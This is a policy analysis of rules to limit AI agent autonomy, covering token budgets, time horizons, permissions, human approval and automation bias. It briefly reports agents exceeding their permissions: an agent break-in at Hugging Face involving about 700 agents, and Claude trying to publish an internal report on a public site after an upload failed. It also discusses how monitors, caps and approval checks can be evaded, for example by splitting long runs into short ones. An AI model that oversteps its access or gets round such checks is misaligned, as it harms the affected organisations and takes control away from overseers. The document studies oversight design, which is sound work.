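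Longer runs made a bigger difference in hacking. AISI estimated the 80% time horizon of the best models on narrow cybersecurity tasks at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the same increase in tokens raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. AISI also found that the number of tokens a task needs is roughly proportional to the time a person needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. Halving the token limit would therefore cut the length of the longest task a model can complete to half if the power is 1.0, or to about 37% if it is 0.7.

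These results suggest that it would be hard to limit autonomy without also limiting capability. If a rule stopped every run at 2.5 million tokens, the system could no longer do long mathematical searches or most of the longer hacking tasks. People could get less done with the model, even though its weights and knowledge would be unchanged.

A person could restore some of the capability lost by limiting a model's autonomy. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised scores by 25.2 points when the software told the model whether it was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Someone who checked a chatbot's answers and asked it to try again would give it the same kind of feedback. On the command-line and mathematics problems, this feedback made no significant difference, perhaps because the models could test much of their work by running code.

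The scaffold matters as well as the length of the run. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a plain agent loop, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 6 for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software defect and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The plain loop also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. The results show that a test in one scaffold can badly underestimate what the same weights will do in another, but they don't show how the models would have done as assistants,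 because all three scaffolds were agents.

### Time horizons and their error ranges

METR's time horizons indicate how much work a permitted model could do without help, and therefore how much a limit would prevent. The estimates have become less certain as models have improved, because few tasks are long enough to test the newer models. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

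In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks the best models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in METR's new set are estimates.

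The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, so the true horizon for an estimate of 40 hours could be anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A law that set a threshold in hours would therefore need a wide margin, and it would limit capability rather than autonomy.

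### Whether a limit can hold when scaffolds are cheap

McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques that any programmer could copy, and mini-swe-agent is only about a hundred lines of code. A rule against writing or owning agent scaffolds would therefore be nearly impossible to enforce. The model's computation is harder to hide, because as long as the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, every step of every agent reaches the developer as a request. The developer can count the tokens and refuse to continue.

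Software outside the model has to enforce limits on how much work it does. Ramp Labs, the research group of the finance company Ramp, told coding agents how much of their token budget they had used and warned them that going over it would fail the task. The agents never mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages, and their token use did not meaningfully change. When Ramp Labs gave them a tool for requesting more tokens, they didn't use it once in over 5,000 turns. These were small budgets in one company's tests, but they suggest that telling an agent to stop after a certain amount of work does little unless a program also cuts it off.

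Users could try to get around a cutoff by splitting one long run into many short ones. This would make the agent less likely to succeed if the runs were independent. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens over several separate attempts helped least on problems where the agent's earlier actions change the state of a computer. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* also treats one long run and many parallel ones as having different effects on success. But the runs need not be independent. The summary that lets a scaffold continue past 130,000 tokens can just as easily be used to start a new session, and the half-repaired program is still on the user's disk. A developer would have to add up usage across sessions, and across accounts if users opened several.

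A token limit can also restrict ordinary conversations. A chat resends its history with every message, so 100 exchanges of 500 tokens each use about 500 × 100² / 2 = 2.5 million tokens, which equals the lower of the two budgets in AISI's hacking tests. A researcher who questioned a chatbot for a day could therefore use as many tokens as an agent trying to break into a computer.

A higher token limit would avoid hindering the researcher but might do little to restrain agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* points out that each additional token brings a smaller gain and that performance eventually levels off. On SWE-Bench Pro, models would have scored almost as well with a limit of 16 million tokens as with 30 million. Hacking performance levels off at a higher budget, so no single limit would suit both coding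 and hacking. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The premise therefore holds for models that stay on a developer's servers, provided the developer enforces the limit and adds up usage properly. Open-weight models have no such point of control.

### Harms that need an agent and harms that need only advice

Some harms, such as the Hugging Face break-in, happen because no person is making the decisions. If the same models had been in a chat window with no tools, an employee would have had to carry out the attack by hand. Low autonomy is a good way to prevent accidents like this, and the loss of control that Cohen and colleagues fear, because a person has a chance to notice that something is wrong.

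Limiting autonomy does nothing to prevent harms for which a model's advice is enough. Help with biological weapons is one example. An attack on a single computer can be another, because the attacker may need only one working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw), which a chatbot can write in a single reply. Developers would still need other safeguards against both.

Labour is the main obstacle to many crimes. One of AISI's tests, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Suppose a similar attack takes 200 commands and a criminal relays each one between a chatbot and a terminal in 30 seconds. One attack would take 100 minutes, and a thousand would take almost 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks. A thousand autonomous agents could attempt them all in an evening. Restricting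 the criminal to a chatbot would therefore greatly reduce the number of attacks in this example, but it would not make each attack harder. Even a novice could manage the first one, because relaying the commands does not require understanding them.

How a limit defines assistant use also matters. If it allows agents that ask for approval, it may offer little protection, because criminals would approve everything and busy employees might too.

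Nobody has measured how much of the danger an autonomy limit would remove, and people who disagree about the limit often have different dangers in mind. It would remove much of the danger for someone who mainly fears that AI systems will escape human control, but very little for someone who mainly fears engineered diseases. The premise that much of the danger comes from autonomy holds for accidents and large-scale crime, but it does not justify assuming that a model is safe because it can only chat.

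### The tool AI debate

The idea of keeping AI as a tool is older than language models. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which argued that the institute, now called MIRI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. In the same way, an advanced AI could work out which action would best achieve a goal, then show the user that action, its likely effects and some alternatives. An agent would make the same calculation and carry out the action. Karnofsky thought tools were the more natural way to build software, and that people could use them to study whether agents were safe before building any.

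Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered in June 2012 with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that a driver can check a route at a glance, but a plan to cure a disease or reorganise an economy would have far too many consequences for anyone to inspect. The tool would have to choose which consequences to show, and to choose well it would need to understand what people care about. He saw building an AI that understands this and acts on it faithfully as the same problem that made agents dangerous. A person who carried out a plan without being able to judge it would provide little protection.

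Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were both partly right. For a couple of years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the most capable general AI systems were mostly tools in Karnofsky's sense, which many people who worried about agents had not expected. But Yudkowsky's objection applies to the administrator who pastes commands without reading them, and to any plan too complex to review. Mathematics is an exception because a computer can check a proof that no person could read, as the Lean checkers did with the Riemann hypothesis, but no such program exists for economic plans.

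Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect tools to turn into agents. The first is that a company that lets its AI act without waiting for a person will be faster and cheaper than a competitor that doesn't. The second is that a system that chooses which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem can learn more than one that receives a fixed set of examples. If Branwen is right about learning, stopping developers from training agents would also make their tools less intelligent.

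Eric Drexler was more optimistic in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that developers could provide very advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a limited task, and could divide even the work of improving AI in this way. Such services could learn by trial and error without having long-term goals in the outside world.

Results from reinforcement learning have since supported much of Branwen's argument about learning. In early 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described how the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a language model by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program could check. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to reason at greater length and to go back over its own work. Developers then used similar methods on coding tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable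 Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in both coding and mathematics. The newer models in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment also solved harder problems and did so more consistently. These skills make a model good both at working alone and at answering difficult questions.

However, the DeepSeek model acted only on its own text. It controlled its reasoning, which is part of what Branwen meant by agency, but it had no accounts, network access or plans lasting for months. Similarly, coding models learn in sandboxes. As Drexler expected, developers can therefore get much of the benefit of trial and error without letting a model act in the world. But they probably cannot teach a model to keep working on a hard proof without also making it more persistent in other tasks.

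Training on long, checkable tasks also seems to have improved models' judgement much less than their coding, so developers who stopped this training might weaken their models' advice less than their programming. METR asked models to design evaluations for its research, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use, though they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

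A good test would compare two frontier models trained alike except that one had no long tasks. No developer appears to have published such a comparison, and without one the premise about training is doubtful for mathematics and software and merely unproven for everything else. A limit on existing models does not depend on that premise, because their training is finished. Unless developers retrain the weights or adjust agency inside the model, the effects of that training remain, and the limit has to work entirely through the scaffold, the permissions and the people involved.

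### What assistant use would cost

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a rough measure of how much paid work agents can do alone. It gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When the best score was 2.5%, few customers would have noticed if only assistant use were allowed. Under the same limit today, a freelancer could still use Fable's drafts and suggestions, but somebody would have to carry out each step of the projects that the agent can now finish alone.

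Such limits would affect software more. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated about 535,000 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. (The account is not neutral, because Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025.) If the Rust version were the same length and a person reviewed it at 400 lines an hour, reading it once would take more than 1,300 hours, or about 33 working weeks. The engineer would also have to copy the code into place, run the tests and report each failure to the model. A company might still think the rewrite worth doing, but it would have to plan for most of a year instead of two weeks.

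Bun is a favourable case for agents, because tests can show whether a translated program behaves like the original. Much office work has no such test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If an agent can reliably do only a quarter of an hour's real work, people already have to check on it often, and a rule requiring these checks would reduce the agent's useful work by less than the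 benchmarks suggest.

People also get more done as the models they work with improve. METR's pilot experiment *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep people involved, but the experiment did not test assistant use. It compared two models rather than an assistant and an agent, and its time limit covered only the hours when a person was actively working.

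Limiting models to assistant use would therefore keep nearly all of their value for medical questions, and much of their value for work that depends on judgement. It would lose the most value on long jobs whose results a computer can check. Agents do these jobs best, and companies have the most reason to automate them, so Branwen's economic argument is strongest there.

A limit can survive commercial pressure. Many countries restrict how long lorry drivers may work, although haulage companies could earn more without the rule. The restriction lasts partly because it also applies to their competitors. Governments also require recording devices in the cabs, because drivers and employers have a reason to falsify the hours. If an AI agent needed a person's approval for each command, the easiest way to evade the limit would be to approve everything. Supervising an agent that runs 300 commands takes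 10 minutes if the person spends two seconds on each, and two and a half hours if they spend 30 seconds reading each one. A rule that only counts approvals would let a company save most of that time, and its competitors would soon do the same.

The limit would probably last in chat products and in professions where a person already has to approve the work. In software it would be under constant pressure, and a company in a country without one could offer the same port in 11 days.

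### The weaker conclusion

According to the original argument, people could give up agents and keep nearly everything else. Of its premises, only the claim that autonomy is a design choice is true without qualification. The claims about enforcement, danger and commercial value are each partly true. The claim about training is doubtful for new models and unnecessary for existing ones.

Governments could reduce the autonomy of models that run on developers' servers without making their short answers worse. This would prevent many accidents and make some crimes much slower to commit on a large scale. It would also reduce what people could accomplish with the models, especially in software and mathematics, so it would limit the capability of the whole system even though the weights stayed the same. Governments would also need separate safeguards against dangerous advice.

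Supporters could accept that drawback and still think the limit worthwhile, because a government can relax it later without anyone training a new model. Critics would point out that being easy to reverse also makes the limit weak, because the model's weights keep all its abilities. A thief who copied the weights, or a developer that switched off the controls, would have a fully capable agent within minutes.

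## What a rule could count: running time, actions, permissions and human approvals

A law against "long-running" agents must define a run, and some agents have no obvious beginning or end. Most scaffolds start when a user sends a task and stop when they finish it. Others have a timer that starts the agent periodically to go through a checklist. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) describes a scaffold in which the agent never stops generating thoughts about whatever it picks, and messages from people are added to the same stream. An inspector could say that such an agent has been on a single run since it was installed, or that it has no runs at all.

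The table compares seven things a rule could count, for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

| Unit | What it measures | Who can observe it | Harmless use it would restrict | Risky use it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per run | How long an agent works without stopping | Deployer; developer only in its own products | Testing a program overnight | A quick attack, or a slow one in short runs |
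| Actions between human decisions | How far an agent gets before a person decides anything | Deployer | Renaming a thousand files | A single action with large consequences |
| Tokens or money per task | How much work the system does | Developer for tokens; whoever pays for money | A long search for a proof | A cheap attack |
| Agents in parallel | Scale at one moment | Developer, for each account | Checking a thousand documents at once | One skilled agent, or many in turn |
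| Memory between runs | Continuity | Deployer | Remembering a user's preferences | Anything an agent can finish in one run |
| Tools and networks | What an agent can reach | Deployer; developer in part | An assistant that searches the web | Commands a person pastes; a faulty sandbox |
| Reversibility of actions | Whether people can undo a mistake | Deployer, if it knows the systems affected | Sending a routine invoice | Many small changes that add up |

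### Hours per run

Hours are the easiest unit to understand, but often only the deployer can measure them. Anthropic can time sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. But when customers connect their own scaffolds to its models, the company has no reliable way to link separate requests into a session, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A one-hour cap would therefore have affected very few turns at the time. These figures cover only interactive use, so they leave out agents that work overnight with no user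 present. Models have also improved a lot since January.

A weekly cap would affect far more people. Anthropic also found that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so a 10-hour limit would mostly restrict ordinary programmers.

Even for a single agent, running time depends on how it is counted. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026), a case study of one researcher's agent, estimates the agent's working time from logs covering 96 active days. Counting each gap between log entries as work, up to a maximum of 30 minutes per gap, gives a total of 579.7 hours. Raising the maximum to 60 minutes gives 674.1 hours, 16% more. A company near a legal limit would prefer the 30-minute maximum.

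### The enzyme search in short runs

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* how copies of Claude Code surveyed 1.9 billion clusters of proteins. The team gave Claude a single brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input. It used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, and ended with 19 reports for people to review.

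In round numbers, 950 agents working for 21 hours make

950 × 21 = 19,950 agent-hours.

If a law had capped each run at one hour, the company could have complied by having each agent save its notes to a file at the end of the hour and starting a new agent to continue from them. If writing and reading the notes took five minutes of each hour, 21 hours of work would have taken just under 23 hours. The company would have needed more than 20,000 separate runs.

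Programmers already split up long jobs in this way. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, lists files used as lasting memory among the common scaffold designs. Hu (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, describes a scaffold that runs existing coding agents in repeated rounds of planning, coding and testing, and keeps a history of every version of the project. Over several days and more than 70 rounds, it built a playable first-person shooter. On three sets of programming problems, agents given three rounds in the scaffold outperformed the same agents without it by an average of 52%. Some of that gain may come from having more attempts. Still, a cap on run length could push companies towards a design that works better than one long run.

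Suppose the law had capped the whole project at 1,000 agent-hours. Splitting the runs would not have avoided the cap. With 950 agents working at once, the allowance would have run out after 63 minutes, and only 47 agents could have worked for 21 hours.

The figure of 19,950 is an upper limit because it assumes that every agent worked from start to finish. Many sessions must have started late, since the agents opened new tasks during the search. Judging by the token count, the real total was probably much lower. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, Claude would have needed about 1,200 hours to generate all 215.6 million tokens, plus some time waiting for database searches. If only generation time counted, a cap of 1,000 hours would have stopped the search about five-sixths of the way through. A law would have to state whether an agent counts as running while it waits for a result.

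The rule would also have to define a project. The agents scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside the enzymes, and a company trying to avoid the cap could have called each family a separate project. A sensible definition would combine runs that serve the same request or use one another's results. Here there was a single request, so the work would count as one project. But if a company asked its agents to "improve our software", everything they did afterward might also count as one project, however long it continued.

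An effective cap can also stop work that does no apparent harm. The agents in this example searched a database and wrote reports, and nobody has suggested that they damaged anything, but a total cap would have stopped them.

### Actions, tokens and money

If a rule limits actions instead of hours, a faster model gains no advantage. Evaluators already count actions. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), for example, describes a test of office work that stops an agent after 250 turns. For a legal limit, the number of actions an agent takes between human decisions would be more relevant, since that is close to what people mean by working alone.

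But an action can be almost any size. An agent with a command line can write a script that deletes 10,000 files and run it with one command. The count can also depend on which log entries an inspector uses. The academic agent's logs contain 2,385 tool-call events but 18,596 messages returning a tool's result, so two counts from the same logs could differ by a factor of almost eight.

Tokens are easier to count, but a law would need a rule on whether to count text that the server has processed before. In May 2026, the academic agent's logs recorded about 74 million tokens, of which 82.9% were earlier text that the server read back from its cache. A limit that excluded this text would have counted under 13 million.

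A token cap would also stop harmless work. AISI's simulated network attack took at least 30 million tokens, and the enzyme search used seven times as many. A cap low enough to prevent one such attack would have ended the search in its first few hours, assuming the search used tokens at a steady rate.

A spending limit has the advantage of covering more than the language model itself. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes letting Claude spend up to $10,000 per target on rented computing while it designed proteins that attach to other molecules. That bought about 2,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that in one arrangement the models could use up to 12,500 chip-hours in a 48-hour session, an average of 260 chips running at once. Most of this computing went through specialised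 biology programs, so a cap on Claude's own tokens would have missed it. Companies already set spending limits for their own reasons. However, a fixed sum buys more computing as prices fall, so a legislature would have to keep lowering the limit.

### Parallel agents and memory

A limit on the number of agents running in parallel would restrict the scale of an operation. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, and no single agent could have carried it out in the same way. A limit of ten would not affect most individual users. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes opening three or four sessions at a time and checking on them when necessary.

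The same limit on how many agents run at once would not restrict a single skilled agent. It would also prevent a law firm from having a hundred agents each read one contract, which is no more dangerous than having one agent read a hundred. The limit therefore makes more sense for agents that can communicate or act on the same outside system than for agents that work separately.

Memory turns short runs into a long one, but a rule against it would not fully solve the problem of splitting. A regulator could in principle order the academic agent's owner to delete its 502 memory-related files after each run. But an agent that repairs software also leaves half-finished code, test results and comments that the next agent can read. To keep one run from helping the next, the company would have to throw away the work. Such a rule would also remove a chat assistant's notes about a user's allergies.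 Memory is more useful as evidence, because if one run reads another's notes, an inspector can count both towards the same project.

### What an agent can reach and what people can undo

Time, tokens and the number of agents all measure how much a system does. Permissions limit what it could affect, and a deployer can set them before the agent starts. An agent with a bank account could do more damage in ten seconds than the enzyme agents could have done in a month with read-only access to a database.

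A list of tools gives only a rough idea of what an agent can do, because a command line is one tool but lets the agent do nearly anything the computer's owner can. The agent's network connection and the accounts it can use matter more. A rule on permissions would also have to distinguish between reading and writing, as with the assistant looking for a hotel.

Reversibility is one way to make that distinction. Safin and Balta treat it as a property of the action that depends on the tool and on how hard the effects are to undo in practice. Claude Code's automatic approval mode uses a similar idea. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can edit files inside the project folder without a check, because programmers can go back to earlier versions. It does need a check before deleting cloud storage, overwriting a project's history or sending internal data elsewhere.

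People can disagree about which actions are reversible. Anthropic's study of autonomy gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. In Safin and Balta's document-sorting system, an email to a government department counts as reversible, because an official who receives the wrong document can send it back. Both classifications are reasonable, because reversibility depends on who receives the email and what it contains. A statute that classified all emails the same way would be wrong in one of the two cases.

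Deleting a published secret doesn't make people forget it, so a regulator would also have to treat any disclosure outside the company as irreversible. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, for example, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A rule about single actions would miss harm that builds up gradually. An agent could change a different customer's record every minute for a week, and even if each change were easy to correct, the company would have 10,080 records to check.

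### How much attention approval takes

Human approval is the usual dividing line between an assistant and an agent. A rule that requires approval depends on a person's limited attention, though it seems to avoid the problem of choosing a unit to count, because the agent can run for as long as the person keeps deciding.

If an agent takes *n* actions an hour and a person needs *s* seconds to review each one, approving all of them takes

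*n* × *s* / 60 minutes of attention per hour.

Suppose the agent takes 300 actions an hour, or one every 12 seconds, and each review takes 15 seconds. The reviewer then needs 300 × 15 / 60 = 75 minutes for every hour of the agent's work, so either the agent waits or the reviewer spends less than 15 seconds on each review. For 950 agents working at this speed, a company would need almost 1,200 reviewers working without breaks.

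Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would take much less of a reviewer's time. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 300 actions an hour would need 2.4 approvals, which would take 36 seconds at 15 seconds each. If the reviewer instead spent five minutes checking each action, approvals would take 12 minutes an hour, and one person could just about supervise five agents.

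The 0.8% is an average over many kinds of work, about half of it software engineering, and Claude could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. An agent that pays invoices would have a much higher share. If a third of its actions were payments, checking each one for 15 seconds would take 25 minutes an hour. That is probably acceptable, since a company that makes 100 payments an hour has good reason to employ somebody to check them.

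### How people approve in practice

People approve almost every request, which suggests that they don't use the 15 seconds the arithmetic assumes. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the software not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

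A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands were safe. To find out, Anthropic hired a research company to run a controlled study with 1,053 professional testers, who worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who saw it after 50 or more prompts.

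The study also tried an automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a person approved. People blocked only six commands that the check allowed, so using both on every command would have stopped 943, barely more than the check alone.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had a commercial interest in them. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful. The company's data from real use also favor the automated check but are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose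 the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically automation bias, and it also affects people with a lot at stake in being right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans, with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A law that required a qualified person to approve an agent's actions would probably work better than one that let anyone approve them, but not well enough to rely on.

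Anthropic, however, concludes from its usage data that a law requiring approval of every action would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening.

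The interruptions are weak evidence of good oversight, though the point about friction is convincing. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A user who notices that an agent is slow may not notice that it has copied a password. People also seem to be less involved in harder work. In the data from customers' own agents, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

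Users scrutinize plans more than commands. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many who reject a plan probably just prefer another approach and have not spotted a danger, but they are at least reading it. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language before any work starts, while a command is a line of code that may follow dozens of similar ones.

### Ways to make an approval mean something

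Safin and Balta describe several design tactics that give a person fewer and better decisions to make. They wrote these tactics for public offices, but all of them can apply to the agent that repairs the login fault.

A *checkpoint* is a pause at a fixed step, regardless of the agent's output or confidence. The company might require one before the repaired code goes live. Because the step is fixed, an inspector can confirm that the checkpoint exists without studying the model. The programmer also reviews one finished repair instead of 300 commands. At 400 lines an hour, a careful reader can review a 20-line repair in three minutes.

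With *escalation*, the agent decides when to stop and ask, for example because its instructions contradict each other or the task has led outside its permitted scope. This saves human attention for unusual cases. Claude Code already does something similar, asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But escalation depends on the agent's judgement, so it works badly when the agent is confidently wrong and not at all when it is trying to avoid attention. OpenAI's agents did not stop to ask whether they should enter Hugging Face. A law aimed at loss of control should count escalation only when something other than the agent triggers it. In Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session bring in a person, and the program shuts down if nobody is there.

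*Tool fencing* limits what a model can do with a tool without taking the tool away. The fence can restrict what the tool reaches, for example by letting a database tool open only test accounts, or the values it accepts, for example by making a payment tool refuse anything above £50. The tool itself checks each request, so the limit holds whatever the model writes, which makes it much stronger than an instruction in the prompt. Fencing can also make approval unnecessary for small payments, leaving the reviewer more time for large ones.

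Under *write staging*, an agent drafts a change to a record, and the real record stays the same until somebody commits the draft. Programmers already work this way when an agent repairs a separate copy of the code and a colleague merges the repair. Payments and official filings can work the same way if the underlying system allows drafts. If it does not, the company has to build a separate holding area, which slows the work down.

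Safin and Balta's second worked example shows how these tactics can leave a gap. A tool matches applicants with public funding programmes. Before it searches, a checkpoint lets applicants correct a profile of their project, including its location and the amount they need. When the tool cannot tell whether someone is eligible, it leaves the judgement to the applicant. Another agent has already translated each programme's conditions into computer code, and nobody approves those rules one by one. A sandbox isolates the code from other systems, but it cannot show that a rule is correct. A mistake in one rule could wrongly turn away every applicant to a programme, and applicants would not see it when they checked their profiles. A checkpoint on each new rule would add few approvals, because programmes change far less often than people apply.

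Some oversight can also happen after an agent has acted. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that agents need more than a human in the loop, and examine auditing after the event, monitoring in real time and steering an agent as it works. Auditing suits reversible actions, because a reviewer can still correct a mistake found the next morning. A person has to decide beforehand whether to allow irreversible actions, such as deleting a backup or publishing a secret.

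A regulator would want to know whether reviewers pay attention, whatever the design. Airports test luggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images, and Anthropic's study used its dangerous command in much the same way. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) use a version of this test in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* that could also show why reviewers fail. They gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, told some that the score came from a person and others that it came from an AI, and measured how far the experts' corrected marks were from fair ones. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers complains that human oversight tends to be assumed to work "instead of being tested".

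A law could require the same of companies that rely on human approval. If a company planted 200 dangerous commands a month and its reviewers approved 170 of them, a regulator could conclude that its agents were in effect running unsupervised. The planted commands would need to be harmless if approved and hard to recognise as tests. They might also make reviewers more attentive, because a reviewer who expects a test has a reason to read each command. Other remedies are at an early stage. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI and six medical cases, tests a prompt intended to make doctors match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the AI's advice. A system that asks for the same click for every command discourages reviewers from adjusting their scrutiny in this way.

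### The combination closest to the intended line

Approving every action would follow the definition of assistant use most literally, but people cannot do it carefully at the speed of an agent, and the evidence suggests that they soon stop trying. A combination of three measures comes closer to what the proposals intend:

- **Narrow permissions.** An agent can work freely in its own workspace and read from approved sources. Fences in the tools, not instructions to the model, keep it away from everything else.
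- **Human approval of irreversible actions.** The agent prepares a draft and a person commits it. The company limits how many approvals one reviewer gives in an hour and tests reviewers with planted commands.
- **A cap on total work per project.** When the agents reach the cap, a person reviews the results and the plan before allowing more. Runs that share a brief or notes count together.

The rule would not limit hours per run. The cap on total work resembles Aguirre's computing limit but would be far lower. Developers could count the work in tokens, with a separate limit on what the agents spend elsewhere.

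Under these rules, the agent repairing the login fault could work all afternoon, and the programmer would approve one change at the end. The enzyme search could also go ahead. If the cap were 1,000 agent-hours and the search really used 19,950, scientists would have to stop and review it about 20 times. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 10 hours, for a discovery that would have taken people much longer to make alone. With a cap of 100 agent-hours, the scientists would need about 200 reviews, taking 100 hours, and would probably start to skim.

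The reviews would also create a record of how much people contributed, which is sometimes disputed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the search as having "only high-level direction from our scientists". CNN reported in October 2026 that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen on what he called essentially the same finding, thought people had probably guided the search more than that.

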